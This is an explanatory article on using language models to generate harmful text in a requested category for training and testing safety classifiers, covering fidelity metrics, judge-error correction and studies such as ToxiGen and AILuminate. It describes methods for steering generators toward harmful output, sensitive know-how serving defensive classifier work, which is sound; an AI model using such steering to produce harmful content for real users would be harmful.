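# Generating text from a requested harm category: how adherence is measured and what training does to it

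## What it means to ask a generator for one category of harm

Category-conditioned generation means using a language model to write examples of one named kind of content. Safety teams use it to produce examples of harmful content, such as fraud or harassment, and then train content classifiers on these examples or build test sets from them. The model is called the generator, and the category name or description it receives is called the condition. Generators often produce text that is harmless, or that is harmful but belongs to a different category from the one requested (off-category text). Condition fidelity, or adherence, is the share of generated texts that belong to the requested category.

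A typical case is a team that wants its classifier to recognise a rare kind of privacy violation. The team needs several hundred training examples and has thirty seed examples, which people have written or checked. It can search real traffic for more, pay people to write them, or have a generator produce the rest.

### Why teams generate harmful text

Searching is slow when the category is rare. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and notes that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. At that rate, someone who drew messages at random would read about three million to find three hundred. Teams can do better than random draws with active learning, in which a partly trained classifier helps choose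 the texts that people label next. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used this method to capture rare events for OpenAI's moderation system. But it requires a stream of real text and a classifier that can already recognize the category to some degree.

Safety training adds to the shortage of harmful examples. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that as developers get better at training models to avoid harmful outputs, those models produce less material for training the next detector.

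Researchers on text classification met the same problem earlier in data augmentation, where they create artificial training data because labels are expensive and some classes have very few examples. In *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021) use "label preservation" for a change to a text that keeps its class intact, and report that other researchers call the probability of this a method's "safety" (unrelated to AI safety). Condition fidelity is closely related, but a generator starts from a class and has to produce a text, whereas augmentation usually starts from a text whose class is already known.

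Collecting harmful text by hand can also distress the people who do it. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), 28.7% of the moderators reported daily exposure to content that they found distressing. This group had more psychological distress and secondary trauma than moderators with less frequent exposure, though general wellbeing did not differ significantly. The association does not establish that the exposure caused the distress. Writing such material may be no easier than reading it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes the work of red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave and therefore have to invent harmful scenarios as well as review the results. With a generator, people do not have to invent the material, but somebody still has to read some of it to check what the generator wrote.

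Test sets also create demand for text in specific harm categories. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, has two parallel datasets, each with 1,000 test prompts for each of 12 hazard categories. Equal numbers per category make it easier to compare policies, but they also mean that the rarest category needs as many items as the most common one.

### The generator as a conditional distribution

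A language model assigns a probability p(x) to every possible text x. A conditional generator assigns a probability p(x | c), the probability of the text x given the category c, and a request for an example is a draw from that distribution. The model builds the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole is a product:

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁, c)

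The condition c appears in every factor, but it may have no effect on the text. A model can accept "fraud" and "harassment" as inputs and return almost the same distribution for both.

The simplest way to supply the category c is to name it in the prompt, with or without a definition. If the prompt gives only the name, the category's boundary depends on what the model associates with that word. A definition can state what the category includes and excludes. Few-shot prompting also adds a few seed examples to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

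These plain methods do well against more elaborate ones, at least on harmless tasks. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared nine baselines and methods and found that prompting beat specialised control methods on most tasks when the models were trained to follow instructions. With the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, human raters gave prompting without examples 7.86 out of 10 for avoiding toxicity and prompting with two examples 7.72. The two specialised methods rated on the same model got 7.35 and 7.48. The stated uncertainty is 0.43, so no single comparison here is strong evidence, and the finding rests on the pattern across tasks. Those tasks involved avoiding toxicity, cheerful sentiment and news topics. A request for harmful text runs against a model's safety training, so the ranking may not carry over.

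A third possibility is to train the model with a label in front of each text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues did this in *CTRL* (2019), with a model of 1.63 billion parameters and 140 GB of text. They took the labels, called control codes, from structure already in the data. Wikipedia articles got one code, Amazon reviews another, and posts from a given Reddit forum a third. After training, the code determined what kind of text the model produced. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the horror code and a positive customer review under the reviews code.

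The weakness of this approach is its fixed list of codes. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) set out to compare its method with CTRL on seven topics, but only five had a matching code among CTRL's roughly 50; "military" and "space" had none. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) notes more generally that this kind of training first needs a dataset containing the desired feature, and that the model is then restricted to the codes in that dataset. For a rare harm category this is nearly circular, because the lack of such a dataset is the reason for generating text.

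A team can train a separate model on each category's examples instead of training one model on all the categories with labels. Each model receives no category label, so its output can't fail to follow one. But each model has only its own category's thirty examples to learn from, and nothing in its training shows where neighbouring categories begin. A list of twelve categories also requires twelve models.

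The remaining methods leave the generator's weights alone and interfere while it writes. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier estimates p(c | x), the probability that a text belongs to the category, and the procedure favours texts that score well:

p̂(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^γ

Here p̂ is the adjusted distribution and the exponent γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 0 the classifier has no influence, at γ = 1 the formula gives ordinary conditional generation, and above 1 it gives the condition extra weight. FUDGE, one of the methods Ashok and Póczos compare, works similarly, using a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether its likely continuation will satisfy the constraint.

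Classifier-free guidance gets rid of the separate classifier. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), and a language model can supply both of these itself, by running once with the condition in its prompt and once without. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), who brought the method from image generation to language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, thus sample from

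p̂(x | c) ∝ p(x | c)^γ / p(x)^(γ−1)

In their human evaluation of an assistant model, raters preferred the guided answers 75% of the time. Guidance nearly doubles the computation and, as earlier work on images had found, reduces variety at high strength. It also has a limit that matters for rare categories. If the model gives the same distribution with the condition as without it, the two terms in the formula cancel, and p̂ equals p(x) whatever the value of γ. Guidance magnifies the difference that the condition already makes to the model's output, including any errors in what the model has learned about the category.

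### From ToxiGen to current practice

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) applied two of these methods to harmful text on a large scale in *ToxiGen*. Detectors of toxic language tended to flag any mention of a minority group, because such mentions mostly appeared in hostile posts. To counter this, they used GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 groups, requesting toxic statements for about half and benign ones for the rest. They indicated which kind they wanted by including example sentences in the prompt, drawn from a pool of 20 to 50 per group. For 14,174 of the statements, they also used a toxicity classifier during decoding to steer the output away from the kind the prompt requested, so that the results would be hard for detectors to classify.

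The condition is still given as text before the text to be generated, as in CTRL, although a written definition now often replaces the short code. The pipeline behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, starts from written subcategories and produces, for each, harmful prompts and harmless ones close to the boundary. ToxiGen had already paired harmful with benign text on the same subject. Hartvigsen and colleagues' practice of training classifiers on the requested label instead of the true one has held up less well, because it is sound only to the extent that the generator followed the request.

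Training can also make a generator respond better to its condition. The two usual forms of training differ in what the model learns from. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example texts, which raises the probability the model assigns to them. For the team with thirty seeds, each example would be a request for the category followed by a text in that category.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of texts that answer the same request, with one text in each pair marked as better. It raises the probability of the better text relative to the worse one. The most common form is direct preference optimization (DPO).

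Whoever builds the preference pairs decides what makes one text "better" than the other. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes SPA-VL, a set of 100,000 items with chosen and rejected responses across six harm domains, used to make models safer. In a pair that teaches adherence, by contrast, both texts could be harmful, and the better one would be the one in the requested category.

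### Harm taxonomies and their overlaps

Asking a generator for one category of harm requires a taxonomy, which is a list of harm categories with their definitions. The taxonomy in *AILuminate* is public, and MLCommons still uses its 12 categories for a family of benchmarks.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
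| Nonphysical hazards | Intellectual property; defamation; nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy |
| Contextual hazards | Specialized advice; sexual content |

Each definition separates acceptable from unacceptable responses, often by a small detail. Defamation must be verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person. Financial or medical advice counts as a hazard when it lacks a disclaimer. If a generator writes the requested advice but ends by recommending a professional, the response falls outside the category because the recommendation serves as a disclaimer.

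Some of the definitions overlap. Hate-motivated violence falls under violent crimes, hate-motivated threats under nonviolent crimes, and demeaning people for a sensitive personal characteristic under hate, so one text could easily fit two of these categories. An earlier version of the benchmark, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), aimed for mutually exclusive categories. *AILuminate* recognizes that a response may be unacceptable under several categories, and instructs annotators to decide only whether it is unacceptable under any. This is sensible for grading chatbots, but it means the labels can't be used to determine whether a text belongs to the category that someone requested.

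Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, criticise benchmarks that give each text a single label, because real violations occur together. In the part of their benchmark that tests for this, 81% of the unsafe texts have more than one label. But they built many of those texts by merging simpler ones, so the figure is not an estimate of how often harms occur together in real texts.

A catch-all category such as "other" is a poor condition for a generator because it gives almost no information about what to write. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) maps the categories in the European Union's database of moderation decisions onto the terms and conditions of online platforms. The category for "other" violations of a provider's terms was mapped to the same passage as scams 352 times and as intellectual property 313 times. These passages are rules about content, not examples of harmful content,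 so the counts measure how much the category definitions overlap.

Fidelity also depends on how many categories the taxonomy has, since the same text can match the requested category when there are 16 and miss it when there are 854. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, uses 11 categories. It rejects some taxonomies with over 50 as too granular, and others because they split cyberattacks finely while grouping assault, drug offences and harassment together. *Opir* (2026) has 16 categories at the top level, 126 below them and 854 at the finest level. Generating 300 examples for each of those 854 would take 256,200 texts, and many of the categories must be rare.

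### What fidelity is not

Four other quantities are easy to confuse with fidelity, and each can be high while fidelity is low. The cases below are invented.

The harm rate is the share of generated texts that are harmful in any category, while fidelity is the share that belong to the requested category. Suppose a team requests 200 examples of fraud and gets 190 harmful texts, of which 40 are fraud and 150 are harassment. The harm rate is 95%, but fidelity is 20%. If the team labels all 200 texts as fraud, it will train its classifier to label harassment as fraud.

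Diversity is the degree to which the texts differ from one another. Another batch of 200 has no repeated phrasing and hardly a repeated subject, because its texts span nine categories. Most measures of diversity would give this batch a high score, but only 24 of the texts are fraud, the requested category, so fidelity is 12%.

Realism is the degree to which a text resembles what people write. In a set of 200 texts requested as examples of fraud, readers think a person wrote 180, but 170 of the 200 are ordinary complaints about a bank. The complaints are convincing, but they are harmless and useless as examples of fraud, so fidelity is 15%.

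Coverage is the share of all categories for which the generator produced at least one text, regardless of which category was requested. (Dong and colleagues use "coverage" for whether a classifier finds every violation in a single text.) Suppose a generator always produces text from the category after the requested one on a list of ten, such as harassment when asked for fraud, and returns to the first category when asked for the last. If each category is requested once, all ten appear and coverage is 100%, but fidelity is zero because no text belongs to the category requested.

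Real datasets show milder versions of this. MLCommons checked the prompts for *AILuminate* on semantic diversity, realism and hazard coverage, among other criteria, and a prompt filed under the wrong hazard could do well on all three. In the human evaluation by Hartvigsen and colleagues, 90.5% of the machine-written statements passed as human work with most annotators. In a separate comparison with 62 toxic requests, only 67.7% of the texts from ordinary sampling were toxic, whereas 95.2% were benign when the request was benign. The toxic figure fell to 40.3% when decoding used the classifier, which was there to pull the text towards the benign side. The paper also reports a figure of 94.5%, but this is the share of *toxic* texts that annotators also called hate speech, not the share of requests for toxic text that succeeded.

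The 67.7% figure is the share of toxic requests that produced harmful text. Fidelity also requires that the text be about the right group. The researchers report that it generally concerned the group in the prompt, with some deviation, probably because GPT-3 conflated groups or mentioned several. Training on the data still improved HateBERT, an existing classifier, from 0.60 to 0.71 on one set of human-written posts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That test only required telling toxic posts from benign ones, so it does not show how much mislabelling a classifier with twelve neighbouring categories would tolerate.

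The generated examples also need to be varied, since one good example copied 200 times would still have high fidelity. Deshpande and colleagues studied the trade-off between fidelity and diversity using activation steering, which adds a vector for the wanted concept to the model's internal state at each step of generation. They estimated each vector from 128 pairs of contrasting examples, then trained detectors for toxicity and three other faults on the steered text. Stronger steering made the responses less diverse. Steered data gave a better detector than prompted data for three of the four faults, but only at 41 of 136 settings. For unfaithful answers from the smaller of their two models, stronger steering kept increasing the presence of the fault, but the detector did best at a moderate strength, so tuning for adherence alone would have produced a worse detector.

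## How adherence to the requested category is calculated

Fidelity for a category c is the probability that the judge puts a text in c when the request was for c:

F_c = P(J = c | R = c)

Here R is the requested category and J is the category the judge chooses. The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or a language model. To estimate F_c, a team requests n_c texts in category c, has the judge label them, and divides the number labeled c by n_c. The formula uses the judge's label because nobody has direct access to the true category, so an unreliable judge distorts the result.

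### The matrix of requested and judged categories

A confusion matrix collects the counts in one table. Each row is a requested category and each column is a category assigned by the judge, with an extra column for texts judged harmless. The counts below are invented and cover 200 requests spread unevenly over four categories.

| Requested | Judged fraud | Judged harassment | Judged privacy | Judged hate | Judged harmless | Requests | Fidelity |
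|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 70 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 80 | 87.5% |
| Harassment | 1 | 48 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 80% |
| Privacy | 10 | 3 | 22 | 0 | 5 | 40 | 55% |
| Hate | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 50% |

The cells on the diagonal, where the two categories agree, add up to 150. The other cells in the four harm columns hold 30 off-category texts, and the harmless column holds 20. Let N_cj be the number of texts requested as c and judged as j, N the total number of texts, N_harmless the total of the harmless column and K the number of categories. Four summary figures follow:

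- Micro-averaged fidelity: Σ N_cc / N = 150/200 = 75%
- Macro-averaged fidelity: (1/K) Σ (N_cc / n_c) = (87.5% + 80% + 55% + 50%) / 4 = 68%
- Harm rate: (N − N_harmless) / N = 180/200 = 90%
- Fidelity among harmful texts: Σ N_cc / (N − N_harmless) = 150/180 = 83%

Micro-averaged fidelity is the harm rate multiplied by the fidelity among harmful texts, here 0.90 × 0.83 = 0.75. A generator with a harm rate of 75% and a fidelity of 100% among its harmful texts would also score 75%. It would write harmless text a quarter of the time but never confuse two categories, whereas the generator in the table confuses privacy with fraud in a quarter of its attempts.

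The harm rate sets an upper limit on fidelity but no lower limit. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), for example, tested whether generators write harmful comments more reliably when they play a described persona. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, personas raised the average success rate from 90.4% to 96.8%. Success meant harm of any kind, so both figures are harm rates.

The two averages differ because the micro average counts every text equally and the macro average counts every category equally. If the team had requested 50 texts in each category and the generator had kept the same success rate in each, the micro average would have been 68% instead of 75%. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) analyses the same measures for classifiers, under the names accuracy and macro recall, and shows that accuracy depends on how common each class is in the data,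 while macro recall does not. The macro average is therefore safer for comparing generators that received different mixes of requests, but the 20 hate texts in the table influence it as much as the 80 fraud texts do.

If the team labels each text with the category it requested, as Hartvigsen and colleagues did, a row also shows how accurate the training labels are. Of the 80 texts that would be labeled "fraud", the judge classified 70 as fraud. The columns show which labels the other fraud texts would get. The judge found 81 fraud texts in all, and 11 of them would be labeled "harassment" or "privacy", which would teach the classifier not to label such texts as fraud.

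### What a generator scores by chance

If a generator ignores the request and produces category c with probability q_c, its fidelity for c is q_c and its macro average is (1/K) Σ q_c. The q_c sum to at most 1, and to less if some texts are harmless, so the macro average can't exceed 1/K, which is about 7% with 14 categories. This limit applies whether the generator spreads its output evenly over the categories or produces only fraud, which scores 100% on fraud and zero on the other 13. Opitz proves the equivalent result for classifiers, where every form of guessing has a macro recall of 1/n for n classes.

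The micro average has no such fixed baseline. In the table above, 80 of the 200 requests were for fraud, so a generator that wrote only fraud would score 40% on the micro average and 25% on the macro average.

A generator can also score below chance. If it answers every request with the next category on the list, all its texts fall one cell to the side of the diagonal and it scores zero. Unlike a generator that ignores the request, it responds to the request consistently, and shifting the labels by one place would raise its score to 100%. A score near 7% and a score near zero therefore point to different faults, and only the full matrix shows the second.

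### Sampling error

With 200 texts, a fidelity of 75% is only an estimate of what the generator would do over many more requests. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate. For an observed share p in n texts, it runs between

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 150 out of 200 the interval is about 69% to 80%.

The more familiar interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1−p)/n), gives 69% to 81%, so the choice of interval hardly matters at this sample size, but it does matter for single categories. If all 20 texts in a category are correct, the familiar formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small evaluations with known true rates to see how often each type of interval contained the true rate.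 With 100 items, the familiar 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. For the hate row of the table, with 10 successes in 20, the Wilson interval is 30% to 70%, which is too wide to tell whether the generator handles hate worse than privacy.

All these formulas assume that the texts are independent. Texts generated from the same seed example tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 texts from ten seeds provide less information than 200 texts from 200 seeds. Bowyer and colleagues tested the equivalent case, in which several questions about one passage form a cluster. They found that in small samples, even intervals with the standard adjustment for clusters excluded the true value too often. They suggest a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster.

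### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge makes two kinds of mistake. It rejects some texts that do belong to the requested category, and it accepts some that don't. Its sensitivity s is the share of on-category texts that it accepts, and its false-positive rate f is the share of all other texts that it accepts. (Specificity is 1 − f.) If θ is the true fidelity, the share p that the judge accepts is

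p = s·θ + f·(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ and obtains the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate accepted 75% of the 200 texts. The corrected fidelity is (0.75 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.65 / 0.80 ≈ 81%. As a check, if about 162 of the texts are on category, the judge accepts about 146 of them and about 4 of the other 38. That makes about 150 accepted texts, or 75% of the 200.

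The correction can also lower a score. With this judge, an observed fidelity of 20% becomes 12.5%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that the two kinds of error cancel at a score of f / (f + 1 − s), which is 50% for this judge. Raw scores are too high below that point and too low above it, so an imperfect judge makes good and bad generators look more alike than they are.

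A team has to estimate s and f from texts that both people and the judge have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as approximately

[ p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)² f(1−f)/m₀ + θ² s(1−s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where m₁ is the number of on-category texts in the labelled sample and m₀ the number of others. With 100 of each, their interval for the example is about 72% to 92%, compared with 73% to 88% if s and f were known exactly. Labelling another thousand generated texts with the judge would shrink only the first term. For a generator with high fidelity, the third term is usually much larger than the second, so people's time is better spent on on-category texts. For this example the recommended ratio is about three on-category texts to one other.

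The estimator depends on three assumptions. The human labels must be correct, or at least define what counts as correct. The judge must accept on-category texts more often than others, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, or the denominator is zero or negative. The judge's error rates must also be the same on the generated texts as on the labelled sample. The share of on-category texts can differ between the two, so a team can include as many examples of a rare category in the labelled sample as it can find.

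The assumption of equal error rates is the one most likely to fail when a team trains its generator. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless texts and 16% of texts from neighbouring categories. If 40% of the misses are harmless and 60% come from neighbouring categories, the overall false-positive rate is 10%. If training then eliminates the harmless texts, all the remaining misses come from neighbouring categories and the rate rises to 16%. A team that still uses 10% will overstate the trained generator's adherence.

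Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in comparisons between two models. He had judges mark the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions, and calculated Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals s − f) for each model's answers. On biology questions, the index for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 with Gemma's answers and 0.38 with Qwen's. Using the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct the results for both could make the comparison confidently favour the worse model. In his simulations, correcting with shared error rates eventually did worse than not correcting. Comparing a generator before and after fine-tuning therefore requires a labelled sample from each version.

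The formula also gives no usable answer for some observed rates. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's sensitivity. The same would happen with a harm category whose label the judge never uses. *Catching One in Five* also notes that its sensitivity of about 0.2 was measured per type of defect, while the rate to be corrected was per turn of conversation, so any correction with it is a rough illustration. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. It estimated its classifier's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that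 the error rates were constant throughout.

A team can use a full matrix of the judge's error rates to correct every cell, instead of treating each text as simply right or wrong. In Lee and colleagues' matrix M, each entry is the probability that the judge chooses category a when the true category is b. If p_c is the list of judged shares in row c, the corrected shares are M⁻¹p_c. This accounts for the difference between harmless and neighbouring texts, but it requires many more labels. For 14 categories and a harmless class, M has 225 entries, and people have to label enough texts in every category to estimate them. In a simulation with six categories and 200 labelled items, the correction moved the estimate for a category with 250 members from 312 to 264, but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8. Lee and colleagues suggest merging some rare categories before applying the correction.

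### Texts with several labels, and judges that give probabilities

A text can belong to two categories at once, as many do in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. If the judge may return several labels, the team needs a rule for what counts as a match. Suppose 150 of 200 texts carry the requested label, and 60 of those 150 also carry a second label. Counting every text with the requested label gives a fidelity of 75%, while counting only texts with that label and no other gives 45%. Giving each text one point, split equally among its labels, produces a score of (90 + 60 × ½) / 200 = 60%.

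The lenient rule suits a classifier that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each category, since a second label does not make the first one false. But it can reward a generator for putting several kinds of harm into every text. It also raises the chance level, because a generator that ignores the request and writes texts that each receive two labels will match about 2 requests in 14, or 14%, instead of the 7% expected with one label. The strict rule is better for a classifier that must choose one category per text.

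The unit of scoring has a similar effect when one request contains several conditions. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) requested reviews that mention given aspects, each with a given sentiment, and had GPT-5.2 check 30 of them. GPT-5.2 found every requested aspect in the reviews. The sentiment was right for 74% of the aspects, but only 53% of the reviews had the right sentiment for all of their aspects.

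Many judges produce a probability for each category and then report the most probable category as a hard label. A team can instead define fidelity as the average probability that the judge gives to the requested category. The matrix still works, with sums of probabilities in its cells instead of counts. The two measures differ most on borderline texts. If the judge gives each of 100 texts requested as fraud a 0.51 probability of being fraud, fidelity is 100% with hard labels and 51% with probabilities.

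Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, also point out that an image classifier that gives the right class a probability of 0.51 scores as well as one that gives it 1.0. The Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the probability and the true outcome, would distinguish the two classifiers, but Ravuri and Vinyals found little practical benefit from using it. Average probabilities estimate fidelity correctly only if the judge is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.7 belong to the category.

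### Judging the prompt or the answer

Teams often generate prompts that a user might send to a chatbot, then collect a chatbot's answers. The judge can label either text. The prompt should belong to the requested category if the classifier screens incoming messages. If it screens a chatbot's output, the answer should belong to that category, but a chatbot may respond to a prompt about fraud with a refusal or a lecture on consumer protection.

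Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, compared the severity of prompts with the severity of the answers they produced. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts covering four categories (hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence) and four levels of severity from safe to high. Each prompt went to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, without a system prompt and with content filtering off. Annotators then labelled every prompt and answer separately, on the same scale. The answer was less severe than the prompt in 61% of the pairs, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%.

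| Category | Harmful prompts | Answers still harmful in that category | Harmful answers whose prompt was safe in that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 329 | 24 (7.3%) | 13 of 37 |
| Self-harm | 106 | 12 (11.3%) | 6 of 18 |
| Sexual content | 189 | 47 (24.9%) | 11 of 58 |
| Violence | 230 | 19 (8.3%) | 14 of 33 |

These counts allow a calculation that the paper does not make. There were 854 harmful prompts and 854 category labels on them, so each prompt had exactly one label. Of the prompts, 102 received an answer that was harmful in the same category, 7 received one that was harmful only in a different category, and 745 received a harmless one. If a team requested these 854 categories and judged the answers, its harm rate would be 13% and its fidelity 12%, but its fidelity among harmful texts would be 94%. If it judged the prompts instead, all 854 would be harmful in their labelled category.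 Almost all the loss of fidelity comes from harmless answers, and very little from answers that are harmful only in another category.

Severity also matters if the request specifies it. Of the 102 answers that kept the prompt's harm category, 79 also kept its severity, so only 9% of the harmful prompts drew an answer that matched in both respects. Another 40 answers were more severe than their prompts, and 32 of these followed prompts that were safe in every category. For example, a neutral historical remark led to a detailed description of violence. Most of these 32 answers were of low severity.

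The annotators wrote the prompts to fill the categories and severity levels, so the rates don't describe ordinary traffic. Hu and colleagues repeated the measurement with 600 public prompts and six models, using GPT-5 as the judge. Sexual content again persisted most often, at 27%. Violence rose to 21% and self-harm fell to 2%, which suggests that the rates depend a good deal on the particular prompts. The change of judge may also have contributed. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 reproduced 92% of the annotators' harm labels on prompts but only 48% of those on answers.

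### Where the measure comes from

Checking generated text against its intended class goes back at least to Kumar, Choudhary and Cho (2020), who compared ways of producing extra training sentences for classifiers of film reviews, voice commands and questions in *Data Augmentation Using Pre-trained Transformer Models*. Their measure, "semantic fidelity", is meant to capture how well a generated text keeps the meaning and class of the sentence it came from. To calculate it, they trained a classifier on all the labelled data for each task, had it label the generated texts, and counted how often its label matched the intended one. This is micro-averaged fidelity with a classifier as the judge. It tests only whether the text kept its class, so a sentence with a completely different meaning in the same class would still count as correct.

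The classifier had to choose one of the dataset's labels, even for a text that fitted none of them, with no counterpart to the harmless column. Film reviews had only two labels, so a generator that ignored the request could score 50%. The classifier had also been trained on the sentences that the augmentation methods altered. This may be why several methods scored 95% or more on film reviews when the classifier was right about only 91.9% of unseen reviews. A later comparison, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Data Augmentation for Emotion Classification in Low-Resource Settings* (2024), used other researchers' existing emotion classifier as its judge.

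A similar test already existed for image generation. In *How good is my GAN?*, Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) evaluated generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, in two ways. For GAN-test, they trained a classifier on real images and had it label generated ones. This measures the image equivalent of fidelity, and they note that a generator that had perfectly memorised a single image would score very well. For GAN-train, they trained the classifier on generated images and tested it on real ones, so a lack of variety also lowers the score.

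Ravuri and Vinyals applied the second test to larger generators and named the result the classification accuracy score. To compute it, researchers replace every image in a training set with a generated image of the same class, train a classifier on the generated images alone, and measure its accuracy on real images. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, a classifier trained on real images was right 73% of the time. Accuracy was 43% with images from BigGAN-deep and 55% with images from VQ-VAE-2, although VQ-VAE-2 did much worse on the usual measures of image quality.

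The classification accuracy score is closer to what a safety team wants, which is a classifier that works on real text. But it can't replace fidelity, because it combines adherence, variety and realism in one number, and a low score doesn't show which of them caused it. It can also miss poor adherence. Ravuri and Vinyals describe a generator that produces correct examples part of the time and noise the rest. If the noise looks nothing like real data, a classifier can learn to ignore it and still score well. By the same reasoning, harmless texts that resemble nothing in the real test data might do little damage to a harm classifier, though each one lowers fidelity.

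*EPSVec* (2026), a method for generating private synthetic data, uses both tests on text. It reports the accuracy of classifiers trained on real text and tested on synthetic text, and of classifiers trained on synthetic text and tested on real text. On the first test, synthetic text from several of the comparison methods scored much higher than real text. Real reviews can have mixed sentiment and real abstracts can span several fields, so even a good judge disagrees with some of their labels. A generator whose text scores higher than real text may be writing examples that are "overly label-obvious". A team can check for this by running its human-written seeds through the same judge. If the seeds score 88% and the generated texts 99%, the generator is probably avoiding the borderline cases that are most useful for training a classifier.

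## How far the judges of category can be trusted

In tests, automatic judges are highly accurate on a few harm categories, such as sexual content, and much less accurate on most others. People also disagree about many of the texts that judges get wrong, so it is often unclear whether the error comes from the judge, the reference label or the taxonomy.

### Relabelling eight datasets of image prompts

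Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, compared eight datasets totalling 119,561 prompts for testing the safety of image generators. The datasets used different and often inconsistent harm labels, so the researchers had GPT-4o mini relabel every prompt. They used 16 categories from one level of the AIR 2024 taxonomy and added "benign" and "harmful – other", for 18 in total. GPT-4o mini received a definition and three examples for each category and gave each prompt one label.

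The researchers then checked 1,316 of these GPT-4o mini labels by hand, marking each one correct or incorrect. They took 1,000 prompts in proportion to the size of each category, then added prompts from the rarer categories until every category had at least 30. The table shows some of the results.

| Label from GPT-4o mini | Prompts checked | Label correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 491 | 96% | 94–97% |
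| Criminal activities | 30 | 91% | 79–98% |
| Benign | 258 | 89% | 85–92% |
| Violence and extremism | 33 | 77% | 62–89% |
| Hate and toxicity | 77 | 75% | 65–84% |
| Privacy | 30 | 66% | 49–81% |
| Discrimination and bias | 30 | 62% | 45–78% |
| Economic harm | 30 | 56% | 39–73% |
| Harmful – other | 66 | 49% | 37–60% |
| Fundamental rights | 31 | 39% | 24–56% |

The average over the 18 labels is 66%, but pooling the 1,316 prompts gives about 80%, because 749 of them had one of the two common labels, sexual content and benign.

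These percentages measure precision, the share of prompts with a given label that were labelled correctly, not recall, the share of a category's prompts that receive its label. The difference matters for crime. The label "criminal activities" was right 91% of the time, but GPT-4o mini moved a high proportion of the prompts that dataset authors had labelled as criminal activity to economic harm, a label that was right only 56% of the time.

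GPT-4o mini also assigned the sexual content label to most of the prompts that dataset authors had labelled as discrimination or bias. The original labels could be wrong, the two definitions could overlap, or GPT-4o mini could have made mistakes. Bavalatti and colleagues attribute the change to ambiguity in the original labelling, and they found on manual inspection that prompts often spanned several categories. A prompt that sexualises members of an ethnic group, for example, could fit both definitions. A judge that gives only one label then has to leave out a correct one, so its label can differ from the original without either being wrong.

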